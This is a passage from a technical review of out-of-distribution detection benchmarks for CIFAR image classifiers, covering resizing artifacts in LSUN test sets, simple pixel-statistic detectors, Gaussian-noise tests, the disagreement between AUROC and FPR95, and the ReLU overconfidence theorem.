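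This suggests a way to find the mistake without retraining the network. A simple classifier that has labelled examples of both groups should separate a trained class from the others almost perfectly, while an ordinary detector should do badly. Balachandran's rule flags a test if the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the detector's is below 65%. It flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate mistakes, missing only the two with CIFAR-10 cats. It wrongly flagged one of 32 correctly built tests, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, because that pair is hard to separate.

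Balachandran applied the rule to 24 standard combinations of networks and OOD datasets, and only the same pair was flagged. Standard CIFAR tests therefore don't seem to make this mistake. But a dataset can pass the rule and still contain trained classes. STL-10 passed, although it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If STL-10's ten classes are equally common, a perfect detector should have an AUROC of about 55%. The detectors scored 77% and 80%, so they must often have ranked STL-10's photographs of familiar animals and vehicles below CIFAR's own.

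## Traces left by cropping and resizing

Careless resizing can make a scene dataset far too easy for a detector, and LSUN is the best-documented case. The resizing leaves patterns in the pixels that CIFAR images don't have, so a detector can score well by responding to those patterns, whatever the photographs show.

### Three datasets called LSUN

Suppose an LSUN photograph of a bedroom measures 256×256 pixels. A random 32×32 crop keeps 1/64 of the area at full detail, and may show only bare wall. Shrinking the photograph to 32×32 keeps the whole scene, but each new pixel replaces an 8×8 block of old ones.

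Liang's group used both cropping and resizing for the ODIN experiments. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) later reported a fault in the resized images and introduced a replacement.

| Version | Photographs | Route to 32×32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN-C | LSUN's 10,000 test images | Random patch from each |
| LSUN-R | LSUN's 10,000 test images | Whole image, badly shrunk |
| LSUN (FIX) | 1,000 training images from each of the ten scene classes | Whole image, shrunk with PyTorch's standard resize operation |

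Researchers often write just "LSUN", but they don't all mean the same version. Ahmed and Courville use it for the cropped images, while Tack and colleagues use it for the resized ones. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) tested the energy score of a CIFAR-100 network on both versions. Its FPR95 was 35.3% on the cropped images (LSUN-C) but 79.5% on the resized ones (LSUN-R).

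### How shrinking creates false patterns

The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies one old pixel for each new one and discards the rest. Take a row of 16 pixels across a striped blind, with brightness on the usual 0–255 scale, and shrink it to four pixels:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Original row, in groups of four | 0 240 240 0 / 240 240 0 240 / 240 0 240 240 / 0 240 240 0 |
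| Nearest neighbour (copy the third pixel of each group) | 240, 0, 240, 240 |
| Average of the middle two pixels | 240, 120, 120, 240 |
| Average of all four pixels | 120, 180, 180, 120 |

The original stripes repeat every three pixels. Nearest neighbour keeps only every fourth pixel, which is too few to reproduce the stripes, so it lands on some dark stripes and misses others. If the row continued, every third new pixel would be dark. This pattern repeats every 12 old pixels, so the blind now seems to have stripes four times as wide as the real ones. This effect, called aliasing, turns detail too fine for the new grid into a coarser pattern that was never in the scene. In photographs it also makes slanted edges jagged and turns fine texture, such as grass or brick, into something like noise.

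The usual remedy is to average the old pixels before sampling. In the example, averaging all four removes the sharp jumps but still leaves a little unevenness.

Averaging too few pixels doesn't solve the problem. In the third row of the table, the program blends only the two old pixels closest to each new one, as some versions of bilinear interpolation do. The first and last new pixels come out brightest, although their groups have the lowest true average. Choosing a method by name therefore doesn't guarantee a clean result. Anirudh and Thiagarajan cite Parmar and colleagues, who examined resizing in OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow and found the bicubic method in another library, Pillow, the most reliable at avoiding aliasing. Bicubic and Lanczos interpolation both take weighted averages over a wider neighbourhood.

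CIFAR's pictures are also reductions of larger web images, but they don't have this kind of jaggedness.

### What CSI found in the old files

Tack and colleagues were developing a detector, also called CSI, that learns to tell images apart from rotated copies of other images and of themselves. While testing it they noticed that LSUN-R and the resized Tiny ImageNet images from the same source contained artificial noise, which they blamed on "broken image operations". To find out how much this mattered, they wrote a detector that uses no neural network at all. It starts from the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

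$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

For the four-pixel results above, this is 115,200 with nearest neighbour, 28,800 with the two-pixel average and 7,200 with the full average. The detector then measures how far an image is from the average of the $M$ training images, in either direction:

$$s(x)=\Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN-R and 90.5% on the resized Tiny ImageNet. On the corrected versions it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, which is no better than guessing. Properly shrunk scenes are about as smooth as CIFAR photographs, so the difference in smoothness came from how the original sets were resized.

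A simple score can also succeed by detecting a real difference in image content. The same detector reached 85.9% on SVHN, presumably because house numbers are smoother than CIFAR's photographs.

The table gives the AUROCs of the smoothness score and several neural detectors on both versions of LSUN. The rotation detectors train a network to recognise how an image has been rotated, or rotated and shifted, and GOAD is a related method. The last three rows use the MSP of networks trained with class labels.

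| Detector | LSUN-R (%) | LSUN (FIX) (%) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness | 95.7 | 44.1 | −51.6 |
| Rotation | 89.2 | 77.7 | −11.5 |
| Rotation and translation | 92.8 | 81.6 | −11.2 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | −10.5 |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | −7.2 |
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | −3.2 |
| MSP, contrastive classifier | 92.8 | 91.6 | −1.2 |
| MSP, CSI classifier | 96.3 | 92.1 | −4.2 |

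Every detector does worse on the corrected images, but the size of the drop varies widely. The rotation-and-translation detector and the contrastive classifier both score 92.8% on LSUN-R but differ by ten points on LSUN (FIX), so results on the old images alone would not show which is better.

LSUN (FIX) uses different photographs as well as a different method of shrinking, which weakens the comparison. The correction also didn't make LSUN a hard test. CSI without labels still does slightly better on LSUN (FIX) than on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 89.2%.

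### The same photographs with four filters

Anirudh and Thiagarajan removed that weakness. They took the same 10,000 LSUN test images and shrank them with four methods from Pillow: nearest neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos. (Pillow's bilinear method averages over the whole block, unlike the two-pixel version above.) They then tested four detectors built on 34-layer ResNets. AMP is their own. It gives the network a random training image along with the difference between that image and the one to classify, repeats this with several training images, and lowers its confidence if the answers disagree. These are the FPR95 values:

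| ID data | Detector | Nearest (%) | Bilinear (%) | Bicubic (%) | Lanczos (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
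| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

With CIFAR-10, the Gram-matrix detector goes from best when the photographs are resized with nearest neighbour to worst when the same photographs are resized with bicubic. It accepts 1.8% of the nearest-neighbour images and 49.0% of the bicubic ones. This detector compares feature statistics from many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and fine texture, so the jagged pixels left by nearest neighbour would be expected to affect it strongly. The MSP's acceptance rate changes by only four points.

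With CIFAR-100, all four detectors depend heavily on the aliasing. Even the MSP gets 15 points worse with bicubic resizing, and the energy score gets 31 points worse. A CIFAR-100 network is less confident on its own test images, so they are harder to distinguish from ordinary scenes once the aliasing is gone.

The three averaging methods never differ by more than four points for the same detector and network. The choice among them matters much less than whether the program averages at all. Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the nearest-neighbour images the most similar to LSUN-R, so the first column is the best guide to what the old files measure. SC-OOD's comparison on Tiny ImageNet showed a similar rise in errors after smoother resizing. Resizing may also explain part of the Mahalanobis detector's collapse on Kim's version of LSUN.

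### Three bell curves against the benchmark

Ahmed and Courville tried an even simpler detector on the test sets from the ODIN paper. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (a weighted sum of three bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, separately for each colour channel, and scored test images by their likelihood. The model describes which colour intensities are common in CIFAR-10. It has no representation of edges or shapes, or even of how neighbouring pixels relate. These are its average precisions:

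| OOD test set | Average precision (%) |
| --- | --- |
| LSUN-R | 99.8 |
| iSUN, resized | 99.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 |
| LSUN-C | 58.1 |

Chance is about 50% if the two sets are the same size. The same model barely beat chance on held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

The striped row suggests how a model that takes no account of neighbouring pixels can detect badly shrunk images. Nearest neighbour gives the values 0 and 240, while full averaging gives 120 and 180. Copying single pixels preserves the very dark and very bright values that averaging removes, and a small excess of them adds up over an image's 3,072 colour values. This explanation is plausible but untested. Ahmed and Courville had no corrected files to compare with, and indoor scenes may have different colours from CIFAR's animals and vehicles. The result on cropped Tiny ImageNet also suggests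 that aliasing in the final step isn't the only cause, although that dataset's makers had already shrunk its pictures once, to 64×64.

The model fails on LSUN-C for the opposite reason. Most of the patches have a uniform colour and texture, and the model gives such patches a high likelihood, as Glow did with house numbers. But measuring the strength of the edges in each image detects LSUN-C with an average precision of about 87.5%, because the patches have so few edges. One crude statistic is enough to detect each dataset, since LSUN-R has too much fine variation and LSUN-C has too little. Liang's pixel distances did not reveal this, since they placed LSUN-R much closer to CIFAR than LSUN-C was.

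Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if something without that ability would probably fail. The three bell curves score 99.8% on LSUN-R, although they can't recognise anything. A neural detector's 99% on the same images is therefore very weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar things.

This doesn't prove that every neural detector uses the same shortcut. The MSP of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier loses only a few points when the aliasing is removed, so most of its success on LSUN-R must come from something else. A poor score on LSUN-R is also still informative, because it means the detector missed a difference that three bell curves are enough to detect.

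### May a detector use any real difference?

One defense of the old files is that the jagged pixels are really there. LSUN-R comes from a different source than CIFAR, so under the source definition a detector that flags its images is right, whatever clue it uses.

The reply holds when the user wants to know about changes in processing. Suppose a software update switches a camera system's resizing from averaging to nearest neighbour. The classifier has never seen aliased images and may start to make mistakes, so an alarm would be useful even if every picture showed a familiar object. LSUN-R is a reasonable test for that purpose, though aliased pictures of CIFAR's own classes would be better.

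A detector that relies on resizing artifacts fails when the aim is to find new kinds of object, because a working system normally passes all its images through the same resizing program. Whether or not that program produces aliasing, jagged edges don't distinguish a familiar dog from an unfamiliar giraffe, since either both images have them or neither does. They distinguish the datasets in the test only because researchers prepared the LSUN images differently from the CIFAR images.

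Lee and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. A self-driving car may meet an unknown type of vehicle, but it will see that vehicle through the same camera and in the same weather as the known ones. They therefore applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to both the ID and OOD images. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%.

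A difference can also be real but specific to one OOD dataset. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a linear detector on the features of CIFAR-100 networks. Given half of an OOD dataset as examples, the detector reached an average AUROC of 94.5% on the other half. With examples only from other OOD datasets, it reached 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that needs no OOD examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Lee and Kang passed all their CIFAR OOD images through the same resizing step, so mismatched final resizing can't be the whole explanation. More of the gain remained on ImageNet, where the detector scored 98.9% with examples from the same dataset and 91.7% without them, compared with 89.1% for the score that needs no OOD examples.

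The reply is stronger for LSUN-C, where the flat patches don't come from a processing error. A piece of bare wall contains no CIFAR object, so a detector should flag it. But flagging bare wall is little evidence that the detector would also flag a sharp picture of a whole giraffe, which has plenty of edges.

Shrinking photographs of the trained classes with the same faulty method can show which cue a detector uses. If the detector flags aliased images of dogs as readily as aliased images of bedrooms, it is responding to the aliasing.

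### Still in use in 2026

In 2020, Tack's group released the corrected images and the code for making them, but many papers still use the old suite. *Catalyst* (2026) tests CIFAR networks on "six common OOD datasets", which include LSUN-crop, LSUN-resize and iSUN. *TASTE* (2026) describes SVHN, LSUN, iSUN, textures and Places365 as standard practice for CIFAR-10.

In November 2026, Shen, Fang and colleagues used LSUN-C, LSUN-R and iSUN "as typically adopted in the community" in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They cite the original LSUN paper and not the correction. Their baseline numbers also suggest that they used the old files. For the energy score, they list FPR95 values of 28.5% on LSUN-R and 8.1% on LSUN-C, close to the 27.6% and 8.3% that Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured on the ODIN benchmark with the same type of network.

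Their results show how little LSUN-R can now tell us about the strongest methods. All the methods below except the MSP train on extra images from Tiny ImageNet, and RecOE is their own. The figures are FPR95 for CIFAR-10:

| Method | LSUN-R (%) | iSUN (%) | Places365 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 53.6 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Energy with outliers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.4 |
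| POEM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| GReg | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| RecOE | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.3 |

All three test sets show scenes and are about equally hard for the MSP to detect. After training on Tiny ImageNet, four methods make no errors on LSUN-R and iSUN but still accept 41% to 58% of Places365. CIFAR objects hidden in the Places365 images account for only three or four percentage points of that. A likely reason for the rest is that the Tiny ImageNet pictures have pixel patterns similar to those in LSUN-R and iSUN, so the networks learned to reject the patterns. If so, the zero error rates are almost no evidence of how these methods handle unfamiliar scenes. RecOE shows an advantage only on Places365, and it looks slightly worse than plain Outlier Exposure on LSUN-R.

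Other researchers have stopped using LSUN with CIFAR. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* follows the OpenOOD suite, whose far-OOD group for CIFAR contains handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and Places365. This avoids the faulty LSUN files, but the textures and Places365 photographs still have to be shrunk, which can leave traces.

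## Gaussian noise as a test

Random noise contains no hidden CIFAR objects and no traces of cropping or resizing, which are two problems with photographic test sets. It is also a common choice. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found Gaussian noise in 22% of 63 papers published from 2015 to 2021, and Places365 in 17%. Published results only partly support the usual complaint that noise is so easy to detect that a good score on it means nothing.

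### The recipes

Liang and colleagues draw each colour value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Both limits are half a standard deviation from the mean, so 30.9% of the values fall below 0 and another 30.9% fall above 1. Clipping therefore sets about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1. In 23% of the pixels, all three colour values are 0 or 1, which makes the pixel pure black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta.

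Other recipes produce quite different pictures. The last two columns here follow from the recipes by calculation:

| Noise | How the program draws each colour value | Values at exactly 0 or 1 (%) | Standard deviation after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, ODIN | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1, clipped | 62 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian, NINCO | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation picked for each image from seven values between 0.05 and 0.5, clipped | 0 to 32 | 0.05 to 0.36 |
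| Uniform | Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0 | 0.29 |
| Rademacher | 0 or 1, with equal probability | 100 | 0.50 |

For comparison, the colour values of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The faintest NINCO noise looks like a slightly grainy grey card, and Rademacher noise has the highest possible contrast.

Papers often specify only "Gaussian noise", which can hide these differences. The Outlier Exposure paper by Hendrycks and colleagues describes its noise only as independent draws from a Gaussian, without giving a standard deviation. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark* describes the Gaussian noise test as ID images with added noise. That is a different test, because a slightly grainy CIFAR dog is still ID under the class definition.

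### Why a simple rule detects it

In a photograph, a pixel usually has almost the same colour as the pixel beside it, because both show part of the same wall, fur or sky. In a noise image, a pixel's colour gives no information about its neighbour's. Suppose that the colour values in an image have variance $\sigma^2$ and that neighbouring values have correlation $\rho$. The average squared difference between neighbours is then

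$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-x_j)^2\big]=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Dividing by the variance leaves the ratio $2(1-\rho)$. For every kind of noise in the table, the ratio is 2, since $\rho$ is zero and the contrast cancels out. For a photograph whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.2. A 32×32 colour image has 5,952 pairs of neighbouring values, so a single noise image's ratio will rarely differ from 2 by more than a few hundredths. A rule that flags every image with a ratio above 1 needs no neural network or training data, and it would catch practically all of the noise and very few photographs.

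Dividing by the variance matters for faint noise. The smoothness detector that identified the badly shrunk LSUN files uses only the squared differences. These average 0.005 per pair for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 0.0125 for a photograph with CIFAR's typical contrast and a correlation of 0.9, so the detector would rate the faint noise as smoother than the photograph.

### The case against noise

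On CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 was 0.0% for both Gaussian and uniform noise with both networks that Liang's group tested. On photographs it ranged from 3.8% to 8.7% with the DenseNet and from 17.6% to 25.5% with the Wide ResNet. ODIN had an advantage because its settings were chosen using 1,000 noise images, but the noise test still can't rank two detectors that both reach zero.

A more serious objection is that success on noise may not carry over to anything else. Hendrycks's group added noise to training images and used these as auxiliary outliers for Outlier Exposure. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before. The group reports the same failure specifically for Gaussian noise added to images from complex datasets.

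Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment with pure noise. Half of their noise images were training photographs with shuffled pixels, and half were uniform noise. They then blurred each image slightly and stretched its contrast to the full range. These images made up half of every batch, and the network was trained to give all classes equal probability on them.

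They also tested "adversarial noise". To make it, a search algorithm starts from a noise image and changes each colour value by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. The result still looks like noise. A third network trained on these altered images instead. These are the AUROCs of the MSP for CIFAR-10 networks:

| OOD test set | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on noise (%) | Trained on adversarial noise (%) |
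| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet, without CIFAR-10's classes | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

Training on noise completely solved the noise test but did not improve detection of CIFAR-100, ImageNet or LSUN images. It greatly improved detection of SVHN images, perhaps because house numbers are smooth, like blurred noise. Testing only on noise and SVHN would therefore wrongly suggest that the method had nearly solved OOD detection.

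The second row is more damaging to the noise test, because the network trained on noise scored perfectly on random noise but almost as low as possible on noise that an algorithm had altered. Its average confidence on the altered images was 98.5%. Good results on 10,000 random noise images are therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle the worst noise image nearby, although an ordinary malfunction is unlikely to produce that image.

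Detectors can also overfit to kinds of outlier other than noise. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, trained a classifier to separate an ID dataset from one outlier dataset, then tested it on outliers from a third dataset. Their outliers included uniform and Gaussian noise and several image collections. The classifier was almost perfect on the two datasets it had trained on but averaged only 68% accuracy on the third, where guessing gives 50%.

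Finally, few real faults would replace the whole scene with independent random values at every pixel, most of them at the ends of the range. A camera in poor light adds grain to a scene, and a covered lens gives a nearly black picture.

### Noise isn't always easy

That a simple rule can detect noise does not mean that a classifier's confidence can. Hendrycks's group tested the MSP on Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise and "blobs", which are computer-generated shapes with sharp edges. These are the AUROCs, with the range for photographs of other subjects in the last column:

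| Network trained on | Gaussian (%) | Rademacher (%) | Blobs (%) | Photographs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 79.9 | 94.5 | 87.8 to 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 75.3 | 70.7 to 75.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.7 | 62.0 | 48.2 | 70.4 to 80.8 |
| Places365 | 72.2 | 47.7 | 41.9 | 61.5 to 96.6 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, Gaussian noise is the easiest OOD set and Rademacher noise is the hardest. The order is reversed for the CIFAR-100 network. The Tiny ImageNet network usually gives Gaussian noise a higher score than its own test photographs. Blurring can also make noise harder. Hein's blurred noise was harder for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than any of the photographs in the earlier table.

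Papers report very different AUROCs for nominally the same Gaussian noise test, sometimes more than 20 points apart. For the MSP of a CIFAR-100 network, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 88%, Liang's group 81.8% with a DenseNet and 84.3% with a Wide ResNet, and Hendrycks's group 64.7%. The networks and their training differ, and the noise probably does too, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

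The choice of score also matters. After Outlier Exposure, the MSP of the Tiny ImageNet network reached 76.5% on Gaussian noise, while a score that uses all of the same network's class probabilities, instead of just the highest, reached 97.1%. The network's output contained the information needed to detect the noise, but the MSP doesn't use much of it.

### What noise costs a density model

PixelCNN++, the generative model that assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR photographs, has an AUROC of 100.0% on Gaussian noise and 44.2% on Rademacher noise. Shafaei's group also found PixelCNN++ surprisingly inaccurate, sometimes worse than guessing, and suspected that its likelihoods are reliable only near the training data. Some arithmetic suggests a more specific explanation for the results on these two kinds of noise.

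No density model can, on average, encode noise in fewer bits per colour value than the noise contains, and more bits mean a lower likelihood. Rademacher noise contains one bit per value because it has two equally likely values. If each colour has 256 levels, uniform noise contains eight bits per value and ODIN's Gaussian noise contains about 4.6. Roughly one of those 4.6 bits comes from the 62% of values at the ends of the range, and the other 3.6 come from the rest.

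Glow, the flow model from the SVHN experiments, needs 3.46 bits per value for CIFAR-10 test photographs. It must therefore need at least 1.1 more bits per value, or about 3,600 more per image, for ODIN's Gaussian noise. Any density model that fits CIFAR-10 about as well will give this noise a lower likelihood than the photographs, so a score of 100% on Gaussian noise is almost guaranteed and doesn't show how the model handles other images.

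Rademacher noise has no such guarantee, since a model could in principle encode it with one bit per value, far fewer than a photograph needs. The 44.2% suggests that PixelCNN++ assigns Rademacher noise and photographs about the same likelihood. Hendrycks's group don't give the scale of their Gaussian noise or test this explanation, so it is an inference, but the limit on the number of bits holds for any of the Gaussian recipes in the first table.

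### The all-or-nothing effect

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply about noise. These are Liang and colleagues' results for the MSP, with the resized LSUN images for comparison:

| Network | Gaussian: AUROC / FPR95 (%) | Uniform: AUROC / FPR95 (%) | Resized LSUN: AUROC / FPR95 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 97.5 / 12.3 | 96.5 / 23.5 | 95.4 / 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.5 / 0.3 | 99.2 / 1.6 | 93.9 / 35.0 |
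| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 81.8 / 95.4 | 83.2 / 88.3 | 70.6 / 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 84.3 / 99.2 | 84.1 / 98.2 | 73.9 / 82.2 |

In the last row, Gaussian noise is easier to detect than LSUN by AUROC, which is ten points higher, but harder by FPR95, which is 17 points higher. The detector usually gives a noise image a lower score than a CIFAR image, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR images, it also accepts nearly all of the noise.

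A small change in AUROC can move FPR95 from 0% to 100% if the noise images all get similar scores. Suppose they all get the same score and 96% of CIFAR images score higher. The AUROC is then 96%. The threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR images is just above the noise score, so FPR95 is 0%. If only 94% of CIFAR images score higher, the AUROC is 94%, but the threshold is now just below the noise score and FPR95 is 100%. When all the noise scores are identical, FPR95 is 100% whenever the AUROC is below 95% and 0% whenever it is above. Photographs get a wide range of scores, so their FPR95 changes gradually.

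The eight noise results roughly fit this pattern. FPR95 is at most 23.5% when AUROC is above 95%, and at least 88.3% when AUROC is below that. The DenseNet's 23.5% on uniform noise shows that the scores vary somewhat.

The AUPR gives a second check because it depends on where the OOD images fall in the ranking. If every noise image sat at one point below 84.3% of the CIFAR images, and there were equal numbers of noise and CIFAR images, the AUPR would be about 92% with ID as positive and 69% with OOD as positive. The Wide ResNet's AUPRs are 90.2% and 70.9%. On cropped Tiny ImageNet, where the same network has a similar AUROC of 82.0%, the two AUPRs are nearly equal, at 83.3% and 80.2%, as they should be if the scores are widely spread.

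Noise scores may be close together because the overall statistics of noise images hardly vary, even though every image is different in detail. For example, the average of the 3,072 values in an ODIN noise image is almost always between 0.48 and 0.52. Image classifiers like these apply the same small filters across the whole image and then average the results, so they should compute nearly the same features for every noise image. Both this explanation and the clustering itself are inferred from the published metrics.

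Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise and 72% on scenes, yet the noise was slightly easier to detect by AUROC. This could happen if the noise scores all lay near 77%, below those of most CIFAR images, while a few scenes had very high confidence and lowered the AUROC for scenes.

The effect exaggerates improvements. On the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, ODIN raises the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 84.3% to 98.5%, past the 95% mark. FPR95 falls from 99.2% to 1.0%. On resized LSUN, the AUROC rises by a similar amount, from 73.9% to 86.0%, but FPR95 falls only from 82.2% to 56.5%.

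The Outlier Exposure paper reverses the definition of FPR95, setting the threshold to catch 95% of the noise, and this changes the effect. If all the noise had one score, the detector would wrongly flag only the CIFAR images below that score, so FPR95 would equal 100% minus the AUROC and would no longer jump. For the CIFAR-100 network on Gaussian noise, that would be 35%, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured 54.3%, so their noise scores must have varied. Even so, in their results noise is harder than LSUN by AUROC (64.7% against 70.7%) and easier by FPR95 (54.3% against 74.0%). Both differences are the reverse of those in Liang's results, as we would expect from the change of definition.

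### Why networks can be confident far from their data

A classifier that has never had noise in its training data might be expected to give it low confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that for a large class of networks the opposite happens if the input is extreme enough. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and it allows for the convolutions, pooling and shortcut connections of ordinary image classifiers. The argument goes as follows:

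1. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network's outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$.
2. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later come back to it.
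3. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. This moves the input outwards along a straight line. The line can't return to any region it has left, and there are only finitely many, so beyond some point it stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ eventually has the highest logit, and its lead over every other class keeps growing.
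5. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so the probability of the leading class $k^*$ approaches 1:

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{\alpha\,(v_l-v_{k^*})\cdot x\,+\,a_l-a_{k^*}}}\;\longrightarrow\;1$$

With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the leading class has a probability of 55% at $\alpha=1$, 88% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, since they would stay tied. Hein's group consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" starting inputs, because a few directions could produce an exact tie.

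ODIN's temperature doesn't prevent this. When the logits are divided by 1,000, the input has to move about 1,000 times further to reach the same confidence, but the limit is still 1. ODIN's pixel shift increases the confidence further. However, the theorem concerns output probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a detector that measures distances between features. It also doesn't apply to every classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, give nearly equal probability to all classes far from those examples.

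The theorem has an important limit for images because colour values can't grow without bound. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and Hein's group both note this restriction. When every value must lie between 0 and 1, there is a furthest possible image. ODIN's noise images are only about 1.7 times as far from the middle of the range as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph is from the average photograph, measured over all 3,072 values. The theorem therefore does not explain the MSP's results on noise.

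Hein's group multiplied uniform noise images by larger and larger numbers until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network. Multiplying by 8.1 gives colour values of up to about 8, which no image file can contain. When the group then clipped the values back to the valid range, more than 99% of the images still got over 95% confidence from either network.

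With a multiplier of 8.1, clipping turns every original value above 0.12 into 1, so about 88% of the colour values are at their maximum and the image is white with scattered coloured specks. The image is valid but shows nothing, yet an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns it to one of the ten classes with almost 100% confidence. The theorem suggested where to look for such images, but the experiment was needed to show that they exist within the valid range. The usual ways of generating noise would not produce them, because they all keep the average value near 0.5.

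Training on adversarial noise reduced the share of clipped images with over 95% confidence to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0.0% for CIFAR-100. It couldn't eliminate high-confidence predictions outside the valid range, where the theorem still applies, but it raised the median multiplier for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Noise as a unit test

Programmers use unit tests to check that software handles simple cases correctly. Passing them doesn't prove that the software is good, but failing one shows that something is wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues propose using synthetic images in the same way. They provide 17 synthetic tests with 400 images each, alongside the hand-checked photographs in NINCO.

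Some of the tests use noise images: Gaussian, uniform, Rademacher, photographs with shuffled pixels, and several blurred versions. Others use plain black, plain white, shades of grey, a single random colour, three broad bands of colour, or thin stripes. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. The paper suggests reporting the number of failed tests next to the results on photographs and leaving the synthetic images out of the average.

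Strong detectors fail the synthetic tests surprisingly often. The table gives the average AUROC on NINCO's photographs, followed by the FPR95 on five of the synthetic tests, for two networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The cosine detector compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the average for each class.

| Network | Detector | Photographs, AUROC (%) | Black (%) | White (%) | Greys (%) | One colour (%) | Rademacher (%) |
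| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 87.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 90.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 91.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision Transformer | MSP | 87.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision Transformer | ViM | 94.0 | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
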